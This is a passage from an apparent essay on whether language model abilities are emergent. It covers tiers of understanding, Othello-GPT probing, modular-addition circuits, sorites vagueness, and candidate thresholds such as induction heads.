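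The network that adds modulo 113 does much better on this test. Five circles describe how it works, and its predictions improved when researchers removed everything else from its output. But the deduction about Dallas also passes. The description "city, then state, then capital" leaves out nearly all of Claude's parameters, yet it correctly predicts that replacing Texas with California will produce "Sacramento". The test usefully distinguishes a structured mechanism from a list of stored answers, but both deductions and abilities can have structured mechanisms.

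Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with their own account. Every engineered system hides details that its users don't need. People can use a calculator without understanding transistors, yet they rarely call its abilities emergent, because engineers designed them. If training on text amounts to programming, a language model's abilities may not be emergent either. Researchers can't determine whether training counts as design by looking inside the network.

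They also set a higher standard, "emergent intelligence", which requires using a few general ideas to solve many different problems. Their example is the inverse square law, which applies to both gravity and electric charge. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, objects that most human expertise would fail this standard. In a 1980 experiment, people read about a general who split up an army to attack a fortress from several directions. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The same idea solves both problems, but in one version only 3 of 15 people found the solution without a hint. Similarly, chess experts lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random.

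Kilov's examples show that someone can have an impressive ability made up of many separate, specialised responses, so an ability does not require a compact mechanism. The examples do not count against the weaker notion of an emergent capability. Kilov also cites an earlier paper, co-written by John Krakauer, which argues that there is no sharp line between knowing facts and knowing how to do things. If that is right, there is no sharp line between the "knowledge" and "skills" in the definition of a higher-order concept either.

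### Tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz sort mechanisms into three tiers of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing through one internal feature. It has "state-of-the-world" understanding if it links such features to represent facts, and principled understanding if it has learned a rule that accounts for many facts.

In this scheme, the deduction about Dallas belongs in the second tier because it relies on features for places and factual links between them. The network that adds modulo 113 reaches the third tier because it uses one procedure to generate every sum. The tiers therefore rank the deduction below the ability, which the coarse-graining test could not do.

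The second tier also includes facts that change. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small model, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. Using linear probes, they could read the state of all 64 squares from its activations once they labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. When they altered a square in this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board. The model seemed to rely less on the internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were then enough.

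That lapse illustrates the scheme's main weakness, which Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge. Models run mechanisms of very different quality at the same time, and a worse one can override a better one. For example, researchers found a circuit that correctly judges whether an argument is logically valid, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can overwhelm it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "all vegetation is an institution." A tier therefore describes a mechanism, and one task may use mechanisms from several tiers.

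In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann revise their account to allow for this. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their successors, so that no juror grasps the whole case. To decide whether a model understands something, they now look for sound mechanisms that reliably become active when needed and control the output.

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that any single scale is enough. In its example, two systems have the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes, so they give identical answers to every question about the map. Both then receive reports on all 15 possible connections between six other places. One system draws a new map, and the other keeps using the old one. Questions about the first map could not have revealed this difference.

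Wu therefore distinguishes four achievements, each needing its own evidence: using a representation, acquiring one from a description, acquiring one from examples, and retaining it. The network that adds modulo 113 uses its rule almost perfectly, but there is no evidence that it could learn another rule after training. A model that picks up a task from its prompt can acquire something new but does not retain it in its parameters, so neither system is simply further along the spectrum than the other.

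### Vague boundaries and real differences

When Cooper and colleagues call their definition "somewhat arbitrary", a reader might take them to mean any of three things:

- The boundary between deductions and higher-order concepts is vague, so some cases do not clearly fall on either side.
- Where the boundary lies depends on what someone wants to use it for.
- There is no difference in kind between the two, only a difference in complexity.

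They say only that it is unclear when latent information becomes complex enough. That is the first claim, and it does not imply the third. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. If that were always true, we could keep removing grains until only one was left, and it would still be a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives a version about childhood, in which a one-day-old is a child, one more day never ends childhood, and so a person 36,500 days old is still a child.

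Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong, but its conclusion is false. A heap can collapse, for example, which a single grain cannot do. Similarly, Carlos's whereabouts and mathematical reasoning could be very different things even if there is no sharp boundary between them. But a vague boundary doesn't prove a difference in kind either. "Tall" is also vague, and tall people differ from short ones only in degree.

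The second claim is also compatible with a real difference. Graff (2000), in *Shifting Sands*, considers whether someone has enough grains of coffee. One grain more or less cannot matter if the purpose is to make a drink, but it can decide whether a finely calibrated balance tips. How sharp the boundary is depends on the purpose, yet whether the balance tips is a physical fact. Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, criticises Graff's wider theory of vagueness, but the example does not depend on that theory.

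For a company handling a deletion request, the most useful boundary is between observed and latent information. The company can delete a document directly, but it has to suppress both latent information and higher-order concepts, so the boundary between those two matters little. A doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis needs a different boundary. Queloz and Beckmann argue that the doctor has to know whether the model tracks the causes of the disease or only repeats medical language.

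### Where a real threshold might lie

Some boundaries seem vague but are sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the question of where a snake's tail begins, which can be answered by finding where the ribs end. Someone who believes in a real threshold between deductions and abilities can hope to discover a similar marker.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) argues that a network's abilities are genuinely new properties of the whole. No single neuron has the ability to recognise cats, for instance, and nobody can derive that ability from a description of what each neuron does. The paper also cites evidence that changing one starting parameter by about one ten-billionth can affect the trained network as much as choosing new values for all of them.

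This sensitivity helps explain why the results of training are hard to predict, but it applies equally to networks that learn deductions and those that learn abilities. Researchers have also worked out how some abilities arise from a network's parts, most completely for addition modulo 113. This suggests that such explanations are possible in principle, though they may remain impractical for most abilities of a large model.

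Some specific thresholds have better support. With standard attention, a model needs at least two layers to form induction heads. The small model that joined facts began to answer new questions at about the time it started to represent Texas the same way regardless of which city led to it. In both cases, researchers can say what changed inside the model and why the new ability depends on it.

These thresholds, however, fall at different points on the spectrum. One lies within the simplest kind of deduction, between memorising answers to whole questions and combining the facts behind them. The other separates models that can continue an unfamiliar repeated sequence from those that cannot. There is therefore good evidence for several real thresholds, but not for a single one at which deductions become abilities.
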